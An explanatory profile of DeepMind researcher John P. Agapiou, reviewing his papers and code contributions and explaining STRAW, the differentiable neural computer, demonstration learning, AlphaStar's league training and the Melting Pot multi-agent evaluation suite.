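# John P. Agapiou: his engineering and research at DeepMind, from hierarchical reinforcement learning to multi-agent AI

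## Who John Agapiou is and what the public record shows

John P. Agapiou works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he builds software for studying how AI agents behave in groups and co-writes research that uses it. His papers there go back to 2016. The early ones deal mostly with agents that learn alone and with the strategy video game StarCraft II. Every paper he has co-written since 2021 is about several agents, or several people, whose choices affect one another. Two open-source tools come from that later period: Melting Pot, a set of games for testing how well trained agents interact with unfamiliar ones, and Concordia, a library for simulating social interactions among characters controlled by a large language model.

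Tools like these matter because cooperation is hard to measure. An agent that does well with copies of itself may do badly with a partner that behaves differently, and two laboratories that each test on their own games cannot compare results. Melting Pot provides a common test, and researchers outside Google have used it. *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, reports on a public competition built around it. Its authors include people from MIT, the University of Cambridge and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in this area.

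### Learning from reward, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its environment and acts, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent is trained to collect as much reward as it can. It has to work out which actions were right from the rewards alone, and these may arrive long after the actions that led to them.

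The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Researchers often write it as π(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observations o. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its internal numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The return is the total reward an agent collects in one episode, which is one run of the game from start to finish. If the agent receives reward r₁ at the first step, r₂ at the second and so on up to the last step T, its return is G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. An action that reduces reward now can therefore still be the better choice if it leads to enough reward later.

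In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. Each agent has its own policy and its own return, but its return depends on every agent's policy, so there may be no policy that is best whatever the others do. The problem each agent faces also changes as the others learn.

Some of these situations are pure contests, such as a two-player match of StarCraft II, where one side's win is the other's loss. Others are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose two agents gather fruit from the same orchard. If both pick with restraint, each gets a return of 10. If one strips the trees while the other holds back, the first gets 14 and the second 3. If both strip the trees, each gets 5. Stripping gets an agent a higher return whatever the other does (14 rather than 10, or 5 rather than 3), but if both agents learn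 to strip, each gets half of what it would have if both had shown restraint. Much of Agapiou's work since 2021 concerns situations roughly like this, usually with more players and far more complicated worlds.

### His position at DeepMind

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, March 2026) lists Agapiou as fourth author and gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind. His papers give his employer but not his job title, and there is no confirmed public statement of his title elsewhere.

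Agapiou's output resembles that of a DeepMind research engineer, a post that combines building experimental software with doing research. DeepMind's *Research Engineer* (2025), a vacancy in game theory and multi-agent systems, listed creating new learning algorithms among the duties. It required a master's degree or a doctorate and at least five years of software development in Python or C++. Google's *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) also required five years of programming, but only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, with a doctorate preferred. DeepMind's *Realising scientists are the real superheroes* (2022) is an interview with Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, one of Agapiou's closest collaborators, who was then a research engineer on the Multi-Agent Research team. This suggests what kind of team Agapiou works with but doesn't establish his own job title.

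### Sixteen papers in ten years

As of May 2026, the CSAuthors profile *John P. Agapiou* listed 16 papers, the latest from March 2026. The author positions in the table below come from dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography (*John P. Agapiou*), for papers up to 2023, and from rankdblp (*john p. agapiou*) for later ones.

Author order is at best a rough guide to who did what. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work and the last is usually a senior researcher, but a place in the middle of a long list means very little. The order can also change between versions. Agapiou is third of seven on the preprint of the 2016 paper on macro-actions (sequences of basic actions that an agent commits to as a unit) and sixth of seven in the conference proceedings. On the contest paper, he is sixth in the copy that Trivedi and colleagues posted on OpenReview, a site for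 conference papers, and seventh in the bibliography. A note of "equal contribution" is more informative because it means the order of those authors does not rank their work. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) lists Agapiou, Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, Duéñez-Guzmán and Joel Z. Leibo as equal contributors. The same four are the corresponding authors, the people readers should write to.

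| Year | Paper | Agapiou's place |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Strategic Attentive Writer for Learning Macro-Actions* | 6th of 7 (preprint: 3rd) |
| 2016 | *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* | 10th of 20 |
| 2017 | *Learning from Demonstrations for Real World Reinforcement Learning* | 10th of 12 |
| 2017 | *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* | 9th of 25 |
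| 2018 | *Deep Q-learning From Demonstrations* | 12th of 14 |
| 2019 | *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* | 18th of 42 |
| 2021 | *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* | 3rd of 6 |
| 2021 | *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* | 4th of 10, equal contribution |
| 2022 | *Hidden Agenda* | 5th of 10 |
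| 2022 | *Melting Pot 2.0* | 1st of 17, equal contribution |
| 2023 | *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity* | 3rd of 9 |
| 2023 | *Generative agent-based modeling … using Concordia* | 2nd of 10 |
| 2024 | *Melting Pot Contest* | 7th of 26 |
| 2024 | *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* | 4th of 14 |
| 2025 | *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents … Using Concordia* | 11th of 18 |
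| 2026 | *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* | 4th of 13 |

The total of 16 is slightly higher than the number of separate projects, because the 2018 paper on demonstrations is the conference version of the 2017 preprint.

Agapiou has no paper from 2020, and his work differs before and after that gap. Up to 2019 his name is usually in the middle or lower part of a long author list. From 2021 he is among the first five authors on eight papers out of ten. The subject changes too, although the multi-agent work had already begun. The 2019 StarCraft paper has "multi-agent" in its title, and AlphaStar, the system it introduced, learned by playing against other agents. But StarCraft is a contest that one side wins, while the 2021 papers study social norms and games in which the players can all gain or all lose. The work changes again in 2023 with Concordia, where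 the agents speak and act through a language model instead of learning a policy from reward. No source gives Agapiou's reasons for any of these changes.

His collaborators changed more gradually, and he began the multi-agent work with two earlier co-authors and several new ones. Vezhnevets was first author of the 2016 macro-actions paper and also worked on both StarCraft papers, and Leibo co-wrote the 2017 demonstrations preprint. Duéñez-Guzmán first appears in 2021, along with Peter Sunehag, Raphael Koster and Jayd Matyas, who return on many of the later papers. The group has been stable since then. Leibo co-wrote all ten of Agapiou's papers from 2021 to March 2026, and Vezhnevets and Duéñez-Guzmán co-wrote nine each.

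### The code

A research engineer's public record can include code as well as papers. DeepMind publishes the code for Melting Pot and Concordia on GitHub, a site where programmers share software and its history. That history is made up of commits, each of which records one change to the code and the name of an author.

By about mid-2025, Agapiou had made 321 of Melting Pot's 510 commits, or 63%, according to *dm-meltingpot*, a page on ecosyste.ms, an open index of software projects. The next most active account, with 77 commits, belonged to a bot that updates the outside software the project depends on. Excluding the bot, Agapiou's share is about 74%. The next most active human contributors were Duéñez-Guzmán, with 54 commits, and Leibo, with 32.

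Concordia is more of a joint effort than Melting Pot. As of 17 June 2025, Agapiou had made 156 of its 885 commits, behind Leibo with 371 and Vezhnevets with 228, according to ecosyste.ms' *gdm-concordia*. The index also computes a "development distribution score" for each project, which is one minus the top contributor's share of the commits, so a project with only one contributor would score 0. Melting Pot scores 0.371 and Concordia 0.581.

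Recent commit counts suggest that more effort was going into Concordia than Melting Pot. Concordia received 574 commits in the year before June 2025. Agapiou made 99 of them, more than the 64 that all contributors together made to Melting Pot over roughly the same period. Melting Pot's latest release as of September 2025 was version 2.4.0, from December 2024, and by then bots were opening nearly all the proposals to change it.

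Agapiou also has a formal role in distributing both tools. According to ecosyste.ms, Melting Pot has two maintainer accounts on the Python Package Index, the public store from which programmers install Python software. One is in DeepMind's name and the other is called "jagapiou". The same two accounts maintain the Concordia package. Maintainers can publish new versions, so the role is good evidence of responsibility for releases, but not of who wrote the code.

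Commit counts are much less informative than their precision suggests, because a single commit can be a corrected spelling mistake or a whole new game. The totals also depend on the counting method. RepositoryStats' *google-deepmind / meltingpot* listed 571 commits for Melting Pot in March 2025, more than the later figure of 510.

A more serious problem is that much of the work was not done in public. DeepMind opened the public Melting Pot repository on 16 July 2021 and released version 1.0.0 the same day, so the team must have written that version elsewhere, and the public history cannot show who did what on it. Agapiou's later changes did not go through public discussion either. He has 321 commits, but ecosyste.ms lists only one pull request (a proposed change that others can review publicly) from him. The Melting Pot and Concordia repositories also contain a few commits under the collective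 names "Melting Pot Contributor" and "Concordia Contributor". When colleagues' work is published through one person's account, it counts toward that person's total instead of theirs. How often this happened with Agapiou's account is unknown.

The commit counts don't measure credit. Vezhnevets is the clearest example, since he is an equal contributor to *Melting Pot 2.0* but none of the project's 510 commits carries his name. A commit log doesn't record ideas, experimental design, the training of agents or the writing of the paper. It shows only that a large majority of the changes to Melting Pot's public code went in under Agapiou's name, and that he has been a steady third contributor to Concordia.

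### Other people with the same name

*Melting Pot 2.0* lists the handle "jagapiou" in its correspondence line, and the GitHub and package accounts use the same handle, so the link between the papers and the code is secure. A John P. Agapiou at University College London studied how neurons in the auditory midbrain respond to differences in the timing of sounds at the two ears (Agapiou and McAlpine, 2008, "Low-Frequency Envelope Sensitivity Produces Asymmetric Binaural Tuning Curves", *Journal of Neurophysiology*), but it is unconfirmed that he and DeepMind's Agapiou are the same person. Some automatically generated academic profiles also appear to include the work of a manufacturing engineer called John Agapiou, which makes their publication and citation totals unreliable.

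## Early DeepMind work, 2016 to 2019: macro-actions, memory, demonstrations and StarCraft

Agapiou's earliest DeepMind paper, *Strategic Attentive Writer for Learning Macro-Actions* (Vezhnevets, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), appeared as a preprint in June 2016. It addressed a weakness of the game-playing agents of that time, which chose one action after each screen and had no plan that lasted longer than a step. The paper introduced STRAW, an agent that plans many steps ahead and learns how long to follow a plan before revising it. STRAW belongs to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes decisions at more than one time scale.

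### Why choosing afresh at every step is a problem

Choosing each action separately works well when the current screen makes the right move obvious, as in the Atari game Breakout, where the player mostly has to keep a paddle under a ball. Frostbite is harder because the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and a single jump is worth little without the ones that follow. A blog post about the paper *Strategic attentive writer for learning macro-actions* (2017) described Frostbite as particularly difficult for deep Q-networks, the best-known Atari agents of the period.

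Exploration is part of the problem. An untrained agent learns what works by trying actions at random, and random single steps rarely lead to anything useful. Suppose an agent can move in four directions and the reward lies five cells to the right. Five random moves will take it straight there about once in 1,024 attempts (4⁵). If "go right five times" is one of ten macro-actions, the agent will choose it about once in ten attempts.

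The hard part was finding good macro-actions. Most earlier work used options, which are more general. An option is a small policy that keeps reacting to observations until it reaches a stopping condition, whereas with a macro-action the agent chooses the sequence of actions, or the probabilities over it, at the start. Researchers usually had to specify subgoals by hand and give the agent extra rewards for reaching them. STRAW needed only the game's ordinary reward.

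### How STRAW plans

STRAW maintains two plans. The action plan is a matrix, Aᵗ, with a row for each possible action and a column for each future step (500 in the experiments). To act, the agent applies the softmax function to the scores in the first column, which gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. It then draws an action at random according to those probabilities.

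The commitment plan, cᵗ, is a single row holding the probability of replanning at each future step. At each step, the agent uses the corresponding probability to draw gₜ, which is either 1 or 0. If gₜ = 1, the agent processes the new observation and revises both plans; otherwise, it continues with the existing ones.

Replanning changes only part of the action plan. Vezhnevets and colleagues borrowed a technique called attentive writing from a network that generated images by altering one patch of the picture at a time. In STRAW the patch covers a stretch of time. The network computes from the observation where in the plan to write and how far to spread the change, reads what the plan already holds there, and produces a patch of new scores. It can stretch the patch over a longer period, but with less detail. The update is

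Aᵗ = ρ(Aᵗ⁻¹) + write(patch),

where ρ shifts the plan forward by deleting the first column, moving the rest up one place and adding a column of zeros at the end. While the agent is committed it only does the shift, Aᵗ = ρ(Aᵗ⁻¹), which saves computation because the neural network doesn't have to run.

By contrast, the network overwrites the whole commitment plan. It picks one future step at which replanning is almost certain, and a learned constant sets the chance of replanning at every other step.

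In an invented example, an agent in a maze can go right or up, and its plan covers five steps. At step 0 it sees a corridor that runs right for three cells and then turns up.

| Step | What the agent does to the plan | Scores for "right" | Scores for "up" | Chance of replanning at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Writes a new plan | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 5% |
| 1 | Shifts it forward | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 | 5% |
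| 2 | Shifts it forward | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 100% |
| 3 | Shifts it, then adds a patch | 6, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | Set afresh |

At step 0 the first column holds 3 for right and 0 for up, so the agent goes right with probability e³/(e³ + e⁰), or about 95%. It has roughly a 90% chance of completing steps 1 and 2 without replanning. If it does, its actions at steps 0 to 2 form one macro-action, most likely "right, right, right". At step 3 it processes a new observation and finds that something now blocks the way up. It adds 6 to the first two scores for "right", which makes going right 95% likely again, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

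The agent learns both plans together. In the published version, Vezhnevets and colleagues train it to minimise

L = Σₜ [ L_out(Aᵗ) + gₜ · α · KL(Q ‖ P) + λ · c₁ᵗ ].

For games, L_out makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes a high chance of replanning at the next step. Replanning with new information rarely hurts, so without this penalty the agent would be less likely to learn to commit to a plan.

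The middle term, a KL divergence, applies to a variant called STRAWe, which adds random noise to the network's summary of the observation before the network writes the plan. One random draw changes several future actions together, so the agent tries different plans instead of varying each action separately. The KL term measures how far the distribution of the noisy summary, Q, is from a fixed bell curve, P, and limits how much information about the observation the summary carries.

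### Text, mazes and Atari

The first experiment used text, with each character treated as an action. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained STRAW to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and recorded the sequences it produced while committed to a plan. The most frequent four-character sequences were also common in the text, and included "the", "ing" and "and" with their neighbouring spaces. This was a check that the method finds real patterns. The paper gives no prediction score to compare with other models.

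The mazes had more to do with planning. The agent lost a little reward at every step and twice as much for walking into a wall, so the best policy was to take the shortest route to the goal. After training on random 11-by-11 mazes, STRAWe replanned mostly at corners and near junctions in a new maze, where a new decision is needed. In larger mazes, the researchers started with the goal close to the agent's starting point and gradually moved it further away during training. STRAWe stayed close to the best possible score. An LSTM, a standard network that carries information from one step to the next, did well at first but fell behind as the distances grew.

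The main test used eight Atari games. Seven required some planning or exploration, and the eighth, Breakout, was included as a check because it rewards fast reactions. For each method, the researchers ran 200 experiments with randomly drawn settings, trained on about two billion frames, and averaged the scores of the best five agents.

| Game | STRAWe | STRAW | LSTM | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
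| Frostbite | 8,108 | 4,394 | 1,281 | 946 |
| Ms. Pacman | 6,902 | 6,730 | 4,227 | 2,014 |
| Q-bert | 23,892 | 20,933 | 23,121 | 22,947 |
| Crazy Climber | 153,327 | 143,803 | 128,932 | 115,944 |
| Alien | 3,230 | 2,626 | 2,984 | 2,300 |
| Amidar | 2,022 | 2,223 | 1,392 | 1,292 |
| Breakout | 386 | 344 | 644 | 106 |

One of the two versions of STRAW had the top score in six of the eight games. The most impressive result was on Frostbite, with more than six times the LSTM's score. The macro-actions there corresponded to jumping between floes and picking up fish. In Amidar, where the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the agent backed away when an enemy blocked its route and resumed its earlier plan once the way was clear. On Hero, the simple feed-forward network did best, which Vezhnevets and colleagues found surprising.

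Six wins out of eight overstate the case for planning itself. Without the added noise, STRAW lost to the LSTM on Q-bert and Alien as well as Breakout. Nobody tested an LSTM with the same noise, so it is hard to tell how much of STRAWe's advantage came from the plans. The scores average the best five of 200 runs, so they show what the method could achieve with good settings rather than how it typically performed.

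The NIPS referees raised related doubts about the submitted version in their published reports, *Strategic Attentive Writer for Learning Macro-Actions* (2016). One suspected that in the mazes STRAW had only learned to repeat the same move several times. Another noted that agents that replanned at random intervals seemed to do as well as STRAW on Ms. Pacman. Vezhnevets and colleagues read the same test as evidence that learning when to replan helps, but it ran for only a fifth of the main training time. If random timing does work as well, the benefit comes from committing to a plan, and learning when to replan adds little. Two referees also thought the paper hadn't shown that the attentive writing was necessary.

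By 2019 other researchers were getting macro-actions in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions* (2019) counted STRAW among the most notable earlier agents of this kind, but its own agent's macro-actions all came from a separate grammar algorithm. None of Agapiou's later papers is about learned macro-actions. The STRAW paper has no contribution statement, so his part in it is not on record.

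### A network with its own memory

Agapiou's other 2016 paper, *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016), introduced the differentiable neural computer, a neural network attached to a separate memory matrix. An ordinary neural network stores information in its connection weights and current activity, so it can't set aside new storage when a task needs it.

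The network reads from all the rows of the matrix at once, giving each row M[i] a weight w[i], so the result is the weighted sum r = Σᵢ w[i]·M[i]. It also weights the rows when writing, partly erasing the heavily weighted ones and adding new content to them. It can set the weights by looking for rows with similar content, by following the order in which it wrote them, or (for writing) by finding unused rows. All these operations vary smoothly with the network's outputs, so it can learn to use the memory through ordinary gradient-based training.

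The clearest result came from a task in which the network received a graph as a list of connections and had to follow a path through it. The differentiable neural computer reached 98.8% accuracy on the last and hardest lesson of its training course, while the best LSTM averaged 37% on the first lesson and never advanced beyond it. Finding the shortest route was much harder, and the system answered 55.3% of four-step shortest-path questions correctly on a map of part of the London Underground.

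A block-moving puzzle involved planning, as STRAW's work did. The network received several goals and only later learned which one to carry out. Graves and colleagues could predict its first move for the chosen goal with 89% accuracy from its memory just after it had stored that goal, many steps before it acted. Guessing from move frequencies gave 17%. So the network had learned to store a plan without a part designed to do so, though only in small artificial tasks with at most 512 memory rows.

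This paper does have a contribution statement, which lists "J.A." once, among seven people who "performed analysis". The statement doesn't list him among those who conceived the project, implemented the networks, ran the experiments or wrote the paper.

### Learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning agents usually perform very poorly for a long time before they improve. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real system such as a data centre's cooling. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) used recordings of someone else doing the task to improve an agent's early performance.

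Their method builds on the deep Q-network, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s: the future reward to expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Demonstrations cover only a few of the possible actions, so training on them alone leaves the other values ungrounded, and some may be far too high. Hester and colleagues therefore added a margin loss:

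J_E(Q) = maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the demonstrator's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.5. The loss is (1.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 0.3, and training pushes the two values apart until the demonstrator's action leads by at least 0.8. The agent imitates the demonstrator using these values, which it can keep correcting from reward. After this first phase, the agent plays for itself. It keeps the demonstrations permanently and applies the margin loss only to them.

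The researchers tested the method on 42 Atari games, using demonstrations from a human who had played each game between three and twelve times. Over the first million steps, it beat a strong agent without demonstrations on 41 of the games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. This comparison is somewhat uneven because only the new method had demonstrations to learn from, but it also did better than three other ways of using the same demonstrations on the two games where the researchers compared them. The method beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the 42 games. Pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in every game.

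Other researchers soon used the algorithm in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) to train agents on a reward learned from human judgements. Hester and colleagues' paper has no contribution statement, so Agapiou's part in it is again unrecorded.

### StarCraft II and AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings, in real time and with only a partial view of the map. In 2017, DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released an interface for training agents to play it. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced this environment, presented beating top human players as a measurable long-term goal. DeepMind's first agents did not win any full games against even the easiest built-in opponent, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018). Agapiou's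 contribution to the 2017 paper is unclear.

Two years later, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that AlphaStar had reached the top human league. At each step it had about 10²⁶ possible actions, too many to explore at random, so it first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked players. Human data also mattered a great deal in later training. In a simplified test, agents trained with all of it reached an Elo rating (a scale of playing strength) of 1,540, while agents trained with none reached 149, well below the game's "very easy" opponent at 418.

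The next stage was reinforcement learning against other agents. In the simplest approach, self-play, an agent plays against its current self. But in StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, so an agent may keep changing strategy without getting stronger overall. Vinyals and colleagues addressed this with league training. They regularly saved frozen copies of the agents and kept them as opponents, so a new strategy also had to work against old ones.

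The league's main agents played half their games against past players, with more games against those they found hard to beat. In these games, the chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against it and p sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. With p = 1, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would appear in 7%, 36% and 57% of the games. Most of the main agents' other games were self-play.

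The league also contained exploiters, agents that didn't have to be good all-round players because their purpose was to expose flaws that the main agents could then fix. "Main exploiters" trained against the main agents, and "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. In the simplified test, adding both kinds raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

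AlphaStar then played people anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's playable races. The researchers limited its rate of action and gave it a camera view similar to a human player's, and a professional player on the team judged the conditions fair. But the final version played only 30 games with each race, and its opponents didn't know who they were facing, so the result is good evidence of its strength against strangers but doesn't show how it would have performed against people who could study it and play it repeatedly. Its opponents were also all rivals, whereas Melting Pot, the next stage of Agapiou's work, includes strangers with whom an agent can gain by cooperating.

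AlphaStar had a distant counterpart to STRAW's commitment plan. With each action, it also chose when it would next observe and act, on average about 370 milliseconds later. Unlike STRAW, it did not output a sequence of future actions.

The contribution statement credits Agapiou with a larger role than his place in the author list might suggest. It lists "J.P.A." among 20 people who "contributed equally" and among 32 who "designed and built AlphaStar". It does not specify which parts he built or list him among those who led the team, managed the project or wrote the paper.

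## Melting Pot: testing how agents behave among strangers

Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, so a high training score may only show that they play well with familiar partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, found an example in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players gain by making the same choice but prefer different ones. They trained one group of agents for individual reward and another for shared reward. The two groups earned similar average returns in training, 10.8 and 10.2. In a test with unfamiliar players, the group trained for individual reward earned 8.3 and the group trained for shared reward earned 1.9.

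This is a form of overfitting, in which a system learns the details of its training data too closely to cope with anything new. The usual check is to test the system on data it hasn't seen. In reinforcement learning that often means building a new game, which is laborious. Melting Pot avoids much of that work by keeping the game and changing the players. An agent's co-players are effectively part of its environment, so new co-players create a new problem.

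### How a test works

A Melting Pot test has four steps:

1. Researchers pick a substrate, which is the physical part of a game: its map, objects and rules. They train agents on it by any method they like. These agents are the focal population.
2. The software fills some of the player slots with bots from a background population that the focal agents have never met. The substrate and the background population together make up a scenario.
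3. It fills the other slots with agents drawn at random from the focal population.
4. Everyone plays, with no further training, and the researchers record the focal per-capita return.

The random draw in step 3 makes a fixed division of labour risky. If one agent has learned only to clean and another only to harvest, a test may include two harvesters and no cleaner.

The bots are mostly trained agents too. Their designers reward them for a particular behaviour, such as cleaning, and can combine several behaviours using simple rules. One bot, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning. The designers then watch each bot play 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

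The focal per-capita return is

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ],

where Rᵢ is player i's return, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players. E[Rᵢ] is the expected return, which researchers estimate by averaging over many episodes.

Clean Up, a seven-player game, shows how this works. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean enough, and a player has to leave the orchard to clean it. Each player would therefore prefer someone else to do the cleaning.

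In an invented episode, four focal agents meet three bots that never clean. The focal agents earn 30, 26, 22 and 18, and the bots earn 65, 60 and 55. The focal group's score is its per-capita return, (30 + 26 + 22 + 18) / 4 = 24, which excludes the bots' returns. If the first focal agent stops cleaning, its own return rises to 45, but the other three fall to 14, 12 and 9. The group's score drops to 20, even though one member did better.

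To compare results across games, the researchers rescale returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. For example, if the worst agent in a scenario earned 4 and the best earned 44, a return of 24 would become (24 − 4) / (44 − 4) = 0.5. The best agent is often an "exploiter", trained directly on the test scenario for its own reward, and the worst is often one that acts at random.

### Majorities, minorities and copies

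Leibo and colleagues explained the types of test with the example of a self-driving car company. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, so they have to work well in both cases.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots. These tests usually check whether cooperation within the group survives a few unfamiliar visitors, such as the three free riders in Clean Up. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents often have to notice and follow local conventions. The 2021 version also had a universalization test, in which every player is a copy of the same focal agent, to show what happens if everyone behaves the same way. In a game about chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents scored an average of 237.9 in training and 1.5 in this test, because some had learned specialised jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

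The first version fully supported only symmetric games, where all players have the same observations and actions available. *Melting Pot 2.0* added roles, which determine what each player can observe and do. Researchers can train separate agents for each role, but they don't know in advance which combination of roles a test will use.

In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the games with roles, 16 players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when most of the plants are the same colour. Some players get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while others prefer green. In one visitor test, four players who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The visitors do best by accepting the green convention, since they are too few to change it.

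### What the experiments found

The 2021 paper introduced 21 substrates and over 80 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues compared three algorithms: the general-purpose A3C and V-MPO, and OPRE, which was designed for multi-agent games. They also trained "prosocial" versions, whose agents shared rewards equally and so learned to maximise the group's return. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. Its lead came mainly from competitive games, and the three did about equally well in mixed-motive ones. Leibo and colleagues ran each algorithm only once per substrate, so small differences between the algorithms could be due to chance.

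More surprisingly, training for collective reward often made agents worse at dealing with strangers. In Stag Hunt, hunting a stag brings a high reward if a partner does the same, while hunting a hare is safer but brings less. Prosocial OPRE agents, which were trained for collective reward, scored 41.6 in training, compared with 29.5 for self-interested ones. Among bots that mostly hunted hares, the prosocial agents scored 2.4 and the self-interested ones 26.4. Leibo and colleagues argue that the prosocial agents did worse because they had met only cooperators in training and were easy to exploit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial agents also did worse among bots that hunted stags (16.4 against 34.1). Another problem the researchers mention may have contributed. When everyone shares the reward, an agent can do little and still receive it, so it may not learn to do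 its part.

Clean Up was an important exception. The table gives average returns from the 2021 experiments.

| Algorithm and reward | In training | With four altruistic bots | With three free riders | Seven copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, individual | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A3C, shared | 36.9 | 380.3 | 3.5 | 20.9 |
| OPRE, individual | 0.0 | 330.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPRE, shared | 72.8 | 290.7 | 18.7 | 16.7 |
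| V-MPO, individual | 0.0 | 280.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| V-MPO, shared | 188.6 | 354.5 | 28.4 | 13.5 |

Self-interested agents learned nothing useful in training because none of them cleaned the river. They did well only when bots cleaned it. Even an exploiter trained directly against the free riders earned nothing. The prosocial agents learned to clean, but their returns fell sharply with free riders or with copies of themselves. Leibo and colleagues concluded that to do well across Melting Pot, an agent would need to switch between self-interest and generosity depending on the situation.

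Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios in 2022. They ran each algorithm three times per substrate, again with a billion steps per agent. This time ACB ranked first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. ACB is an updated version of A3C, which came last in 2021. They thought its improvement came mostly from a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in the first study. So the earlier ranking may have reflected this component more than the algorithms themselves. They did not tune each algorithm carefully and presented the results as a rough guide to what standard methods can do.

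Prosocial agents again did worse overall but better in Clean Up and several other games. Scores were close to random in the cooking games, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag. In one cooking scenario, an agent that acted at random beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. In a game called Coins, no algorithm had learned to cooperate, and their rescaled scores looked good only because the random agent did so badly.

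Agapiou also co-wrote three related studies. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learned from public punishments what their group disapproved of, and were motivated to punish it too. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the group. *Hidden Agenda* (2022), by Kopparapu and colleagues, introduced a game in which players don't know who is on which team. Agents learned to form partnerships and vote without using language. Madhushani and colleagues' 2023 study gave agents different social value orientations, which are preferences about how to divide reward between themselves and others. This produced varied behaviour, and agents trained to respond to it did better with strangers in some games.

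### The argument for simulated societies

*Melting Pot 2.0*, which lists Agapiou first, also describes AI research as split into two branches. One improves what AI systems can do and usually measures it with tasks a system does alone, such as recognising images. The other studies effects on society, such as unfair bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. Agapiou and his colleagues argue that this split allows capability researchers to build and deploy systems without thinking enough about the social consequences, and to consult the other branch only afterwards.

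As a remedy, Agapiou and colleagues propose bringing simulated social consequences into capability research. Researchers can use AI to simulate agents, build small artificial societies and see what happens when the agents interact, much as some economists do with computer models of markets. They accept that measuring effects in the real world will always be desirable. They also aim to make AI more capable. They think human intelligence stands out mainly for its social skills, including negotiation, teaching and trust, and that agents may develop similar skills if they have to solve social problems.

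Clean Up can show that a training method produces free riders before anyone uses it in a real product. But none of these games would reveal that a system invades privacy or spreads misinformation, which are among the harms the argument starts with. The two aims can also conflict. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an agent able to make credible commitments could use them for threats as well as for peaceful agreements.

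The main score also ignores how the background players fare. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring these players' returns separately, as a possible sign of how trained agents might affect people. Leibo and colleagues had already done this in 2021 and found that background players earned more, on average, with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones, even though some of the prosocial agents had lower main scores.

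### The 2023 contest

This omission mattered in the NeurIPS 2023 contest, which attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. Its organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked the entries by focal per-capita return alone.

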